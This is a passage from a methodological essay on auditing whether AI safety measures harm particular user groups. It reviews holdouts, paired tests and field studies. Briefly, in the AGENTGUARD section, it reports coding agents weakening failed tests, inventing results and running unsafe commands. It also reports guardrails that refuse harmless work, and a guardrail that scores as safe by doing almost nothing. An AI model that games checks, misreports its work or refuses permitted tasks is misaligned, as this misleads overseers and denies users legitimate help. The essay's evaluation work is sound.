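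A user's 18th birthday is another kind of cutoff, because OpenAI removes the teen protections when an account holder turns 18. An auditor could compare users shortly before and after that date. Users can't choose when they were born, although many people lie about it online. But the comparison would cover only people of about 18, when school may be ending and the law starts to treat them as adults. Ads may also start to appear at 18, so a drop in wellbeing would not necessarily mean that the protections had been helping.

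The most reliable option is to leave a random 1% of eligible users without the measure, as a holdout. This small-scale random assignment lets the operator estimate the measure's effect in every group that has enough members in the holdout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 6 points in a group with 10% support, the operator needs about 88 members of the group in the holdout. That requires a holdout of about 880 people, which is 1% of 88,000 eligible users. Detecting a loss of 2 points takes about nine times as many people.

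Even a smaller holdout would show that the reversal is false. If it contained 100 night users, and many more night users had the mode, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 points either side of the estimate. An estimate near the true value of +2 would then clearly rule out a loss of 10.

A holdout withholds protection from people who may need it, which is a serious concern when the measure is meant to keep children away from material about self-harm. An operator could limit the holdout to users whose age the classifier can't judge, or only delay the measure by a few weeks. With the first option, the auditor can learn only about the uncertain cases, and with the second, only about short-term effects.

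A holdout can also correct the much larger set of data from ordinary use. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (2018) describes how. The analyst first estimates group effects from the observational data, then uses the holdout to learn how the error in those estimates varies with users' characteristics. In the night-time example, the observational effect is −10 at night and +2 by day, while the holdout would show about +2 for both, so the correction is +12 at night and 0 by day.

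This relies on the error following a simple pattern. Suppose instead that the observational estimate is 12 points too low only for new accounts active at night, which are a third of all night accounts. A correction that depends only on time of day would add 4 points for every night account. The new ones would still look 8 points worse off than they are, and the old ones 4 points better off.

*Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (Aloui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs even less from the experiment, only the participants' outcomes and none of their characteristics. This helps when privacy rules prevent the operator from linking records. But without characteristics, the experiment can't show directly which group's estimate is wrong. In the night-time example, the experiment would put the average effect at 2 points instead of 0.8.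 That gap could come from an error of 12 points for night users or an error of 1.2 points for everybody. The method has to rely on its model of the hidden confounder to tell the two apart.

A simpler method for an auditor with only a few suspicious rules is to search for rules in the large observational dataset and test them in the holdout. Hidden confounding may produce many false alarms, but the random comparison will eliminate most of them. It won't recover a harmed group that confounding has hidden from the search, so the auditor should also test a few groups that are worrying for independent reasons, even if the observational data show them gaining.

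## Running the same case with and without the measure

A holdout leaves some users unprotected, but an operator can test part of what a safety measure does without involving users. A tester can send a chatbot the same message twice, once with the stricter mode on and once with it off, and compare the replies. A doctor can't compare two drugs this way, because the first can't be undone before the patient tries the second.

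A paired test removes the assignment problem because every case (a prompt, a conversation scenario or a task) is run both with and without the measure. Hidden confounders therefore can't make the two arms differ, and every group of cases has a comparison. However, the test measures what the system does, not how users fare.

### Noise between runs

The tester still can't treat the difference between two replies as the measure's effect, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts across runs, such as a refusal in one and an answer in another. Even at temperature zero, where the model always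 picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% of the prompts did not get the same verdict in all five runs, partly because the AI judge that gave the verdicts was inconsistent.

This noise can look like harm. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply to a prompt in 30% of runs, and a filter changes nothing. If a tester runs the prompt once with the filter and once without it, there is a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance that only the reply with the filter is unsafe. Across 1,000 such prompts, the filter would seem to cause harm on about 210 and to help on another 210.

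The noise also varies by kind of request. In one of the models, Larsen found unstable verdicts for 89% of copyright-related prompts but for none of the 15 about self-harm. An auditor who searches for the worst-looking groups will therefore tend to find the noisiest kinds of request.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise between runs from the noise that comes from the choice of cases. For a paired test with N cases and K runs per arm, the standard error of the average effect is

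√[(σ_c² + σ_r²/K) / N],

where σ_c is how much the true effect varies between cases, and σ_r is the run-to-run noise in the difference between one pair of replies. Repeating runs shrinks only the second part. In Wang's comparisons of language models, that part was usually the larger one. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half had to differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result when the analysis ignored the pairing. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance may differ for safety.

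New cases reduce the standard error more than repeats if both take the same effort. For example, if the effect of the filter above (σ_r² = 0.42) varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 100 prompts with one run per arm give a standard error of 6.8 points. Ten runs per arm reduce it to 2.9 points. Running 1,000 prompts once per arm takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 2.1 points. Repeats make sense when cases are scarce, for instance because clinicians have to write them, or when the tester wants to know about one particular case.

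A tester who controls the model can also use the same random draws for the runs with and without the measure. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, start with the example of two identical models, which always give the same answer when they share draws. If the draws are separate, the answers differ by chance, and it takes many runs to establish that the models are equally good. Sharing draws doesn't change the average difference between two systems, and it reduces the noise whenever they tend to succeed and fail together. In the paper's experiments, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%.

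Shared draws are likely to help most when the two systems are similar. A safety prompt changes the wording of a reply early on, and the shared draws then apply to different sentences, so they probably help less in long conversations. A filter that only checks finished replies is easier to test, because the tester can generate one reply and see what the filter does to it.

### Fitting rules to the differences

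Paired data make the rule ensemble simpler. For each case i, the auditor averages the scores of the K runs in each arm and subtracts:

Dᵢ = (mean score with the measure) − (mean score without it).

The average of Dᵢ over the cases with characteristics x estimates their group effect. The auditor can therefore use ordinary RuleFit to predict Dᵢ, without an S-learner, a T-learner or a propensity score. If a chatbot handles some topic badly in both arms, the subtraction cancels that weakness before the auditor fits a model. The intercept captures the effect that all cases share, and each rule's coefficient is a departure from it.

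The rules may use only characteristics fixed before the run, such as the topic, the language or the user's stated age. They can't use the length of the conversation, because the measure may change it. If a test contains nine variants of one scenario, honest splitting requires all nine to go into the same half of the data. Otherwise, the held-out half will partly repeat the half used for the search.

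Published paired tests of safety measures show how much a measure's effect can vary from one kind of case to another. They compare groups that the researchers chose in advance, so they don't show how well a rule ensemble would find the groups that a measure harms.

### A safety prompt for teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations about mental health. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 variants. For example, the teenager accepts the chatbot's suggestion to tell a parent in one variant and declines it in another. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. About half the conversations used no added prompt. The rest used a prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and included instructions to put safety first, encourage outside support and avoid emotional dependence. Another language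 model judged the replies against 22 criteria.

The table gives the percentage of applicable ratings that were failures, so a decrease is an improvement. The team counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any variant.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| **Acute harm and safeguarding** | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
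| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| **Medical and therapeutic boundaries** | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| **AI identity and relationships** | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |

The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. It did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, and the rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm stayed near 75%. Some of the gains were partial. On emotional dependence, the share of replies that partly met the criterion rose from 42% to 67%, but only 18% met it in full.

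The failure rate fell for all 18 chatbots in all three areas, a total of 54 comparisons. This is good evidence against a broad reversal, but some of the falls were small. GPT-6.1 Sol's failures on medical and therapeutic boundaries went from 11 of 125 ratings to 10 of 130, which is also compatible with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the failure rate. Each area also pools several criteria and many kinds of teenager, so the average could hide harm to a narrower group.

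The size of the benefit depended on how the teenager behaved. Without the prompt, declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points compared with accepting it. With the prompt, the increase was 1.6 points, so the prompt reduced failures by about 16 points more for teenagers who declined help than for those who accepted it. The extra benefit was much smaller for teenagers who pushed back when a chatbot set a limit. Pushing back raised failures on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it.

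The two conversations diverge after the first reply, so the pairing is incomplete. A criterion about self-harm applies only if self-harm comes up, which can depend on what the chatbot asks. For Mistral Large 4, criteria on acute harm applied 234 times without the prompt and 287 times with it.

Differences like this can make an improvement look like a harm. Suppose self-harm comes up in 40 scenarios without the prompt, and the chatbot fails in 20 of them, or 50%. With the prompt, it fails in only 18 of the same 40. But it also asks more questions, so self-harm comes up in 20 additional, harder scenarios, and it fails in 15 of those. Its failure rate is now 33 out of 60, or 55%, although it did better in the 40 scenarios that can be compared. An auditor can avoid this error by comparing only scenarios in which the criterion applied both with and without the prompt.

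### Guardrails for AI agents

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested 15 written rules for an AI coding agent, such as not weakening a failed test to make it pass. They gave the agent 100 tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, and ran every task three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands or invented results, fell from 69.0% of runs to 26.7%. The share of runs in which the agent did everything right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

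Three reviewers then judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 guarded runs.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, with no gain in safety | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe, and legitimate work lost | 1 |

That makes 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. Most of the adverse effects were refusals to do harmless work, not new dangers. Adverse effects were most common under the rules for producing files and reports (29 cases) and for understanding a project and finding files (27). These counts add up to more than 32 because one run can trigger several kinds of rule. An engineer can use them to decide which rules to rewrite, but an auditor can't use them to define groups of tasks, because these rules trigger only in the guarded arm.

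Forty-one tasks showed abnormal behaviour only without the rules, and three only with them. Those three may not be real reversals. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of misbehaving in each run of a task, with or without the rules, and one abnormal run in three is enough to count the task as abnormal. The task then has a 25% chance of looking abnormal only with the rules, so a dozen such tasks would produce three of these cases on average. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

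Another kind of guardrail uses a language model to predict the result of an agent's next action, and blocks the action if the prediction looks dangerous. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests four models with and without such a guardrail on office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The table shows how many points the scores changed with the guardrail, on scales from 0 to 100.

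| Model | Workflows: safety | Workflows: task completion | Household: tasks completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |

On the workflows, safety rose for all four models, while task completion fell for three of them. On the household tasks, the four models gained 0.8 points on average, but three of them did worse. This looks like a reversal, though two of the three losses are small and the results come without margins of error. Leaving out runs whose safety could not be determined also turns GPT-5.6-Terra's loss into a gain of 2.2 points.

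The choice of outcome matters just as much. When the researchers reversed the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score on the workflows rose to 90.1 and its task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so an auditor who scored only safety would have rated this broken guardrail above the working one.

Both studies of agents measure tasks, not users. Rules fitted to their data could identify kinds of work that a guardrail disrupts, such as writing reports. To find out which users the guardrail harms, the operator would also need to know who gives the agent those tasks.

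### Simulated users with different vulnerabilities

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied the user instead of the safety measure. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. A language model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. A second model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more concerning behaviour.

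The scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Simulated users in good mental health, added as a control, had lower scores than the vulnerable users as a whole. Chatbots generally behaved well with users who had OCD, but less well if those users also sought emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. A short rule with two conditions can describe such a pattern.

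The audit had no arm with a safety measure, so it can't show a reversal. Its results are evidence that a system's behaviour depends on the user's profile, which makes it plausible that a measure's effect does too. The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

The researchers also ran a paired experiment that comes close to testing a measure. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation with a calmer one, let the conversation continue, and compared the result with a version that kept the original reply. The calmer version stayed less concerning for the next five exchanges, by about 0.4 points on average.

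### From simulated cases to real users

None of these tests can show how a person fares afterwards. A teenager whose chatbot declines to say "I love you" might talk to a friend, or might switch to another app that will say it. Only studies of real users can measure that outcome, because a tester can rerun the chatbot with and without the measure but can't rerun what the teenager does next.

Simulated users may also behave unlike the people they stand for. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. On a 0–100 scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated users were too cooperative, giving all their details at the start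 and seldom pushing back when the agent made a mistake. A stricter mode that frustrates real people might therefore look harmless in a simulation.

An audit of harmed groups is less reliable if the simulation fits some groups less well than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. If a filter misclassifies phrases that these speakers use but the simulator never produces, a paired test will miss the harm however many times the tester runs it.

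Clinicians checked the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* and rated most of the replies they saw as realistic, but no teenagers checked them. Replaying real conversations would help only until the measure changes a reply, because after that nobody knows what the real user would have written next.

The tester also chooses the mix of test cases. Suppose a measure prevents 20 failures per 100 conversations about self-harm and causes 10 per 100 conversations about homework. In a test with equal numbers of each, the average effect is a gain of 5 per 100, and homework is the reversal. If real use is 90% homework and 10% self-harm, the average effect is a loss of 7 per 100, and self-harm is the reversal. The operator can correct the average by weighting each kind of case by its share of real use, which it can estimate from its logs. An outside auditor without those logs can report the effect on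 each kind of case, but not how many users are affected.

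## What field studies of safety measures have found

Most of the evidence on how safety measures affect real people comes from outside AI systems. The measures studied include a mass ban on Reddit, a Twitter prompt to reconsider an offensive reply, and hospital alerts that warn doctors about kidney injury. Two other studies involve chatbots, but neither tested a safety measure on a deployed assistant's own users. The kidney alerts provide the best evidence that a measure harmed one group, but this evidence does not prove that the effect reversed for that group.

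### Reddit's mass ban

In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums because of hateful and toxic content. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) uses 53 million comments by nearly 34,000 people to examine how the ban affected users of the 15 most popular banned forums. The researchers studied regular users, who had posted in a banned forum every month from December 2019 to March 2020, and removed 741 accounts that behaved like bots. For comparison, they drew about 17,000 people from three large forums that stayed open and removed anyone who had also posted in the 15 banned forums.

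A classifier scored the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 1, and a rise counts as harm. The researchers compared the seven months before the ban with the seven months after. Nobody could post in the banned forums afterwards, so they used only comments made elsewhere on Reddit in both periods. The results therefore leave out the ban's most direct effect, which was to remove what people had been posting in those forums.

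| | Users of banned forums | Comparison users |
|---|---|---|
| Active before the ban | 16,540 | 16,937 |
| Stopped posting after the ban | 15.6% | 1.8% |
| Mean toxicity before, among those who stayed | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Mean toxicity after, among those who stayed | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| Comments per person after the ban | About 400 | About 800 |

Cima and colleagues use difference-in-differences to estimate that the ban lowered toxicity by 0.006, or 4.1%, among users who stayed. The users who left had been more toxic, averaging 0.167, and nobody knows how they behaved on any sites they moved to.

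*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis with no comparison group, put the fall at 6.6%. The later analysis's comparison group explains very little of the difference between the two estimates, because that group's average hardly changed. Most of the difference arises because the earlier analysis used medians and the later one used means. The median fell further than the mean, as one would expect if most people improved slightly while a few got much worse.

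Both papers report such a minority, the 5% of users who became over 70% more toxic. If the ban caused this, it improved behaviour on average but worsened it for these users, though the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The later paper gets 70% by comparing a rise of 0.1 with the group's average score after the ban, 0.141. (Using the average before the ban gives 68%.) About 700 people, the 5%, had average scores that rose by more than 0.1, but the 70% does not describe how much each of them changed. Someone who went from 0.30 to 0.41 is in the 5% even though their toxicity rose by only 37%, while someone who went from 0.05 to 0.14 is left out even though their score almost tripled.

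Some of the 700 would also have crossed the line by chance, since each person's average depends on which comments they happened to write. Suppose a person's habits never change and their comment scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If they wrote 500 comments before the ban and 100 after it, their average would almost never rise by more than 0.1, but with only 10 comments after it, the average would rise that much about 10% of the time. The study counts anyone who posted even once after the ban as having stayed. However, Cima and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on people with stable and substantial activity, so sparse posting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

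The 5% figure can be checked against the share of comparison users whose toxicity rose by more than 0.1, since no ban affected them. The later paper doesn't give that share, but the published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. If changes in toxicity follow a bell curve, and users' before and after scores are equally correlated in both groups, about 2% of comparison users rose that much. The ban might then account for about 3 of the 5 percentage points. Even this could be too high, because comparison users wrote twice as many comments each, which makes their averages less noisy.

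Cima and colleagues found changes of more than 0.25 in either direction among 0.13% to 0.22% of users in the comparison forums and almost 6% of users in one banned forum. This is the best evidence that the ban, or something else that affected the same people, caused extreme reactions. In that banned forum, however, the falls outweighed the rises.

In 11 of the 15 banned forums, the rises clearly outweighed the falls, which Cima and colleagues interpret as resentment. But most of the large changes among comparison users were also rises. This may be because both groups wrote fewer comments in the second period, which made their later averages noisier. Most people score close to zero and can't go below it, so the extra noise produces more very high averages than very low ones. The researchers acknowledge that the George Floyd protests and the pandemic could also have affected people in political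 forums more than others.

A further problem for an audit is that Reddit could not have identified, before the ban, the people whose toxicity would rise. The researchers found no link between a person's change in toxicity and the number of banned forums they had used. In the two worst results among 15 forums, average toxicity rose by 0.002 among 328 users of one forum and by 0.018 among 72 users of another. Both rises are small enough to be due to chance, especially as the worst of 15 results, and the paper's difference-in-differences table shows slight falls for the same two forums. The study therefore offers some evidence that the ban made certain individuals more toxic, but none that it did so for a group that a rule could describe.

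Using toxicity as the outcome also limits what the study can show about harm to users. When someone becomes more toxic, much of the harm falls on the people who read their comments. Losing a community might have hurt or helped some of the banned users, and toxicity scores would not show either effect.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider a reply

Random assignment removes most of the doubts about confounding, and Twitter used it to test a milder measure in early 2021. When a classifier flagged a reply as probably offensive, Twitter showed the user a prompt with options to edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the trial, in which Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 people to see these prompts or not for up to six weeks. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

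People who could see the prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 sent by the others. The total number of replies did not change significantly. People outside the trial were also slightly less likely to send offensive replies to prompted users.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the original drafts and judged 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive.

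Those three replies are unusually direct evidence of harm in individual cases, because the draft and final version show what each person was about to post when the prompt appeared and what they posted after seeing it. If 3% of all revisions were more offensive, the prompt made about 0.7% of prompted replies worse. But the 3% comes from only 100 revisions, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Nothing is known about the three people, so their replies can't show whether the prompt backfires for a particular kind of user.

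Katsaros and colleagues compared occasional and frequent offenders. People who got only one prompt during the trial cancelled 11% of their first prompted replies, and so did people who got five or more. This suggests that frequent offenders also respond to the prompt, but it does not estimate the prompt's effect on them, because it leaves out people who saw no prompts.

Adding those people would not solve the problem, because the prompt affects how often someone offends. In the arm without prompts, 9,450 people wrote a fifth offensive reply, compared with 8,232 in the arm with prompts. The prompted people in this group had continued despite several warnings, so they were probably more determined than the unprompted ones. Comparing the two could therefore make a helpful prompt look harmful. An auditor should group people by how often they offended before the trial.

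The trial was large enough for such an audit. A group containing 5% of participants would have about 5,500 people in each arm. If offensive replies varied as much within that group as in the whole trial, an analyst testing one rule would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% rise. The Katsaros paper does not include such an analysis, so its average result does not rule out a harmed group of that size.

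A count of offensive replies also doesn't measure how the prompt burdens the people who see it. Before the trial, reviewers judged that about 5% of the replies the classifier flagged were not toxic. If those mistakes mostly affected people who write in a particular dialect, that group would face more needless interruptions. The researchers also point out that someone defending themselves against abuse may find the prompt unfair. To find out whether the prompt left any of these people worse off, Twitter would have had to measure more than the tone of their replies.

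### Chatbots that talk to people about toxic comments

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested an AI chatbot as a safety measure on Reddit. Working with the moderators of seven forums, they invited people whose toxic comments had been removed to talk with the chatbot about their behaviour. About 12% agreed, giving 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

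Some participants took the conversations seriously, and a few expressed remorse or asked for advice. The tone depended heavily on how the chatbot approached them. In the first wave, it asked about the removed comment, and 29% of conversations included hostility while 12% included reflection. In the second wave, it asked broader questions about online behaviour, and hostility appeared in 11% of conversations and reflection in 34%.

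The better conversations did not lead to measurably better behaviour. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, neither any single version of the chatbot nor all versions combined significantly changed participants' toxicity, their activity or the chance that moderators would remove another of their comments. An operator that judged the chatbot only by its transcripts would have seen a large improvement between the waves and missed the lack of a measurable effect on behaviour.

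Foote and colleagues considered whether the chatbot had helped some people and left others worse off. They compared people who had hostile or reflective conversations with the rest, found no meaningful difference in how they changed, and concluded that opposing effects were probably not the main explanation.

That check is weak because the conversation took place after assignment. The control group had no conversations, so nobody knows which of its members would have been hostile. Suppose the hostile participants had just had an unusually bad month and would have improved by 2 points without the chatbot, but it made them 2 points worse. They would show no change, just like people the chatbot didn't affect. Comparing treated and control participants who were similarly toxic before the trial would avoid this problem. The researchers had that information and found that more toxic participants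 were much more likely to be hostile.

Even with a better split, the trial could have detected only large effects in small groups. If the 893 participants had been divided equally between chatbot and control, a group containing 10% of them would have had about 45 people in each arm. That would have given the trial an 80% chance of detecting a harm of 0.6 standard deviations, twice the loss in the running example of the stricter mode. The trial also provides no evidence about the 88% who did not take part, who may have been more hostile to the idea.

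### Refusals and the harm they do

Refusals are the most familiar safety measure in chatbots. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to each rate eight chatbot replies. The requests were all worded neutrally, such as a request for some classic jokes. The researchers gave each participant a harmless or malicious reason for asking, and each reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal.

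Participants preferred a full answer to any of the refusals, but a reply that offered general information without usable details caused less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. In a separate test of nine language models, few used this approach often.

This was a survey experiment with prewritten replies, not a field study. The participants played a role, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in it. The malicious and harmless "users" were therefore not real groups that a chatbot operator could find in its records. The researchers also did not balance the sample by age or background, so it is a poor basis for comparing age groups or people of different backgrounds.

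However, user ratings can mislead an auditor about the outcomes of refusals. Participants preferred full answers even when they had been told to ask with malicious intent. An auditor who scored a filter by user satisfaction would conclude that it harmed almost everyone it refused, including people it had stopped from doing something dangerous. Zheng and colleagues measured frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again, which matter to users and operators, but they did not measure what happened to anyone after a refusal.

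Counting refusals by group, as *Dialect vs Demographics* did, has the same limitation. Unequal refusal rates may be unfair in themselves, but the effect on a group also depends on what each refusal does. Suppose a filter refuses 10% of one group's requests, and each refusal benefits the user by 2 points on average because many of the refused requests were about dangerous drug doses. The group gains 0.2 points per request. The filter refuses only 5% of a second group's requests, but these are mostly questions about symptoms, and each refusal harms the user by 3 points on average. That group loses 0.15 points per request. An auditor who looked only at refusal rates would investigate the first group, even though the filter harms the second.

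### Kidney alerts in hospitals

The clearest sign of harm to an identifiable group comes from a hospital alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook because it has no obvious symptoms. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up that appeared when a doctor or nurse practitioner opened an affected patient's record. The alert used a fixed rule about changes in a blood test, not a trained model.

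The trial covered 6,030 patients in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The record system randomly assigned which patients would trigger the alert. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. The percentages below for the teaching hospitals are calculated from the trial's totals.

| | Patients | With alerts | Without alerts | Relative risk (95% interval) |
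|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six hospitals | 6,030 | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 20.9% | 21.6% | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |

On average, the alerts made no detectable difference. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. At the lower rate, about 27 fewer patients out of 379 would have died. In the teaching hospitals, patients with alerts were slightly less likely to die, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

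This is strong evidence by the standards of subgroup claims. The alerts were assigned at random, death is an unambiguous outcome, and the difference is large. Before the alerts began in the hospitals where the harm later appeared, Wilson and colleagues also added to their plan a test for differences between hospitals. Its p-value was 0.05, which is borderline significant.

The researchers split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching after they had seen the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six. If the researchers had chosen the worst pair, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value for deaths in those hospitals from 0.003 to 0.045, and the p-value for the main outcome from 0.006 to 0.09. This correction is probably too harsh, since teaching status is an obvious way to divide hospitals, but the finding still needs confirmation.

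The trial also didn't establish a reversal, in which the alerts would help patients in one kind of hospital and harm them in the other. The average effect was close to zero, so there was no clear overall benefit to contrast with the harmed group. For deaths, the Gail–Simon test for a reversal gives a p-value of 0.09, because the evidence of benefit in the teaching hospitals is weak. The alerts may have had no effect there and harmed patients in the other hospitals.

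Nobody has explained the deaths. Patients with alerts were more likely to receive intravenous fluids (38.4%, compared with 34.8% of patients without alerts), and too much fluid can be dangerous. But the changes in care that the researchers measured did not appear to account for the worse outcomes. "We don't have one clear culprit," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021).

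Patients' characteristics could not explain the differences between hospitals in the trial. A rule ensemble given only ages, diagnoses and test results would probably have missed the harm, because the harm depended on where patients were treated. In a chatbot audit, the equivalent of recording the hospital would be to record which app or organisation gave each user access, as well as facts about the user.

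The other is how long the harm went unnoticed. The ethics boards considered the alert a minimal risk and did not require patients' consent, partly because it seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. An independent safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but only for all six hospitals combined, where nothing looked alarming.

### Aiming the alerts at patients who benefit

Later research has not settled whether the alerts harm patients in some hospitals. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injuries were less likely to get worse. These results are averages over many hospitals, so they can't confirm or rule out harm in a few of them.

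Whether a study finds a benefit seems to depend a great deal on its design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which found that patients did better with alerts. Three randomised trials were less favourable. One, which Wilson led at the University of Pennsylvania, found more dialysis among surgical patients with alerts, although dialysis can reflect closer attention as well as worse health. A hospital that relied on the non-randomised studies could have adopted the alerts expecting a benefit that the trials did not find.

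More sophisticated measures have also had disappointing results on average. ConsultantLive describes a 2024 trial in which doctors received recommendations tailored to each patient. The doctors changed several aspects of care, but patients were no less likely to get worse, need dialysis or die. In a University of Chicago trial covered by Pharmacy Times (2026), a machine-learning model picked out high-risk patients for an early visit from a kidney specialist, but this didn't improve their outcomes either. The model predicted which patients were likely to get worse, not which would benefit from a visit.

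*For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that Wilson's group analysed the Pennsylvania trial a second time, using uplift modelling, another name for estimating group effects, to look for patients whom the alerts might help. The analysis picked out older patients, women and people with lower initial levels of creatinine, the waste product that the blood test measures.

The researchers then designed a trial, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*, to test such predictions on new patients. A model estimated the probability that an alert would help each of 2,046 patients. In one arm, only patients with a probability above 50% triggered alerts, while in the other, only those whom the model did not expect to benefit did.

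The overall comparison between those arms can make the model's recommendations appear to work when they only led to more alerts. If the model had no skill and alerts helped everyone by 2 points, an arm that gave alerts to 70% of patients would gain 1.4 points on average, and an arm that gave them to the other 30% would gain 0.6. The analyst can avoid this problem by comparing patients with similar scores across the two arms, since chance decided which of them had alerts. Among patients with low scores, that comparison would show directly whether the alerts do harm.

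The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. It took place only in teaching hospitals, so it can't show whether the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals would happen again. It is still a good model for confirming an audit, because it takes a prediction made in advance and tests it on people who played no part in producing it.

None of these field studies used a rule ensemble. The uplift model in the kidney trial is the closest equivalent, but it gives each patient a score rather than producing a short list of rules that doctors could read. An analyst could try a rule ensemble on the files from the six-hospital trial, which are public under the title *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020). If the inputs included each patient's hospital, the method would have a fair chance of finding the group with the extra deaths. Success would show that the method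 can recover a known pattern from real data. Only a trial in other non-teaching hospitals could show whether the alerts caused those deaths.

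## How an audit of a deployed assistant would run

An operator that wants to search for harmed groups has to make most of the important decisions before anyone gets the safety measure, because later analysis can't recover an outcome that nobody recorded or a comparison group that never existed. The operator should write down in advance which outcome it will use, which characteristics can form rules, how many rules it will test and how large a loss would make it act.

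### An outcome that means the same in both arms

The number of harmful replies per conversation is easy for the operator to count from its logs, but it can be a misleading outcome for the audit because it falls when conversations get shorter, even if replies are no safer. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, with or without a stricter mode. If refusals in the stricter mode end many conversations early, the average conversation might shrink from 10 replies to 4, and the average number of harmful replies would drop from 0.2 to 0.08. The count falls by 60%, although each reply is as likely to be harmful as before. It falls most among people who give up soonest after a refusal, so the rule ensemble could make the most frustrated users appear to have gained most.

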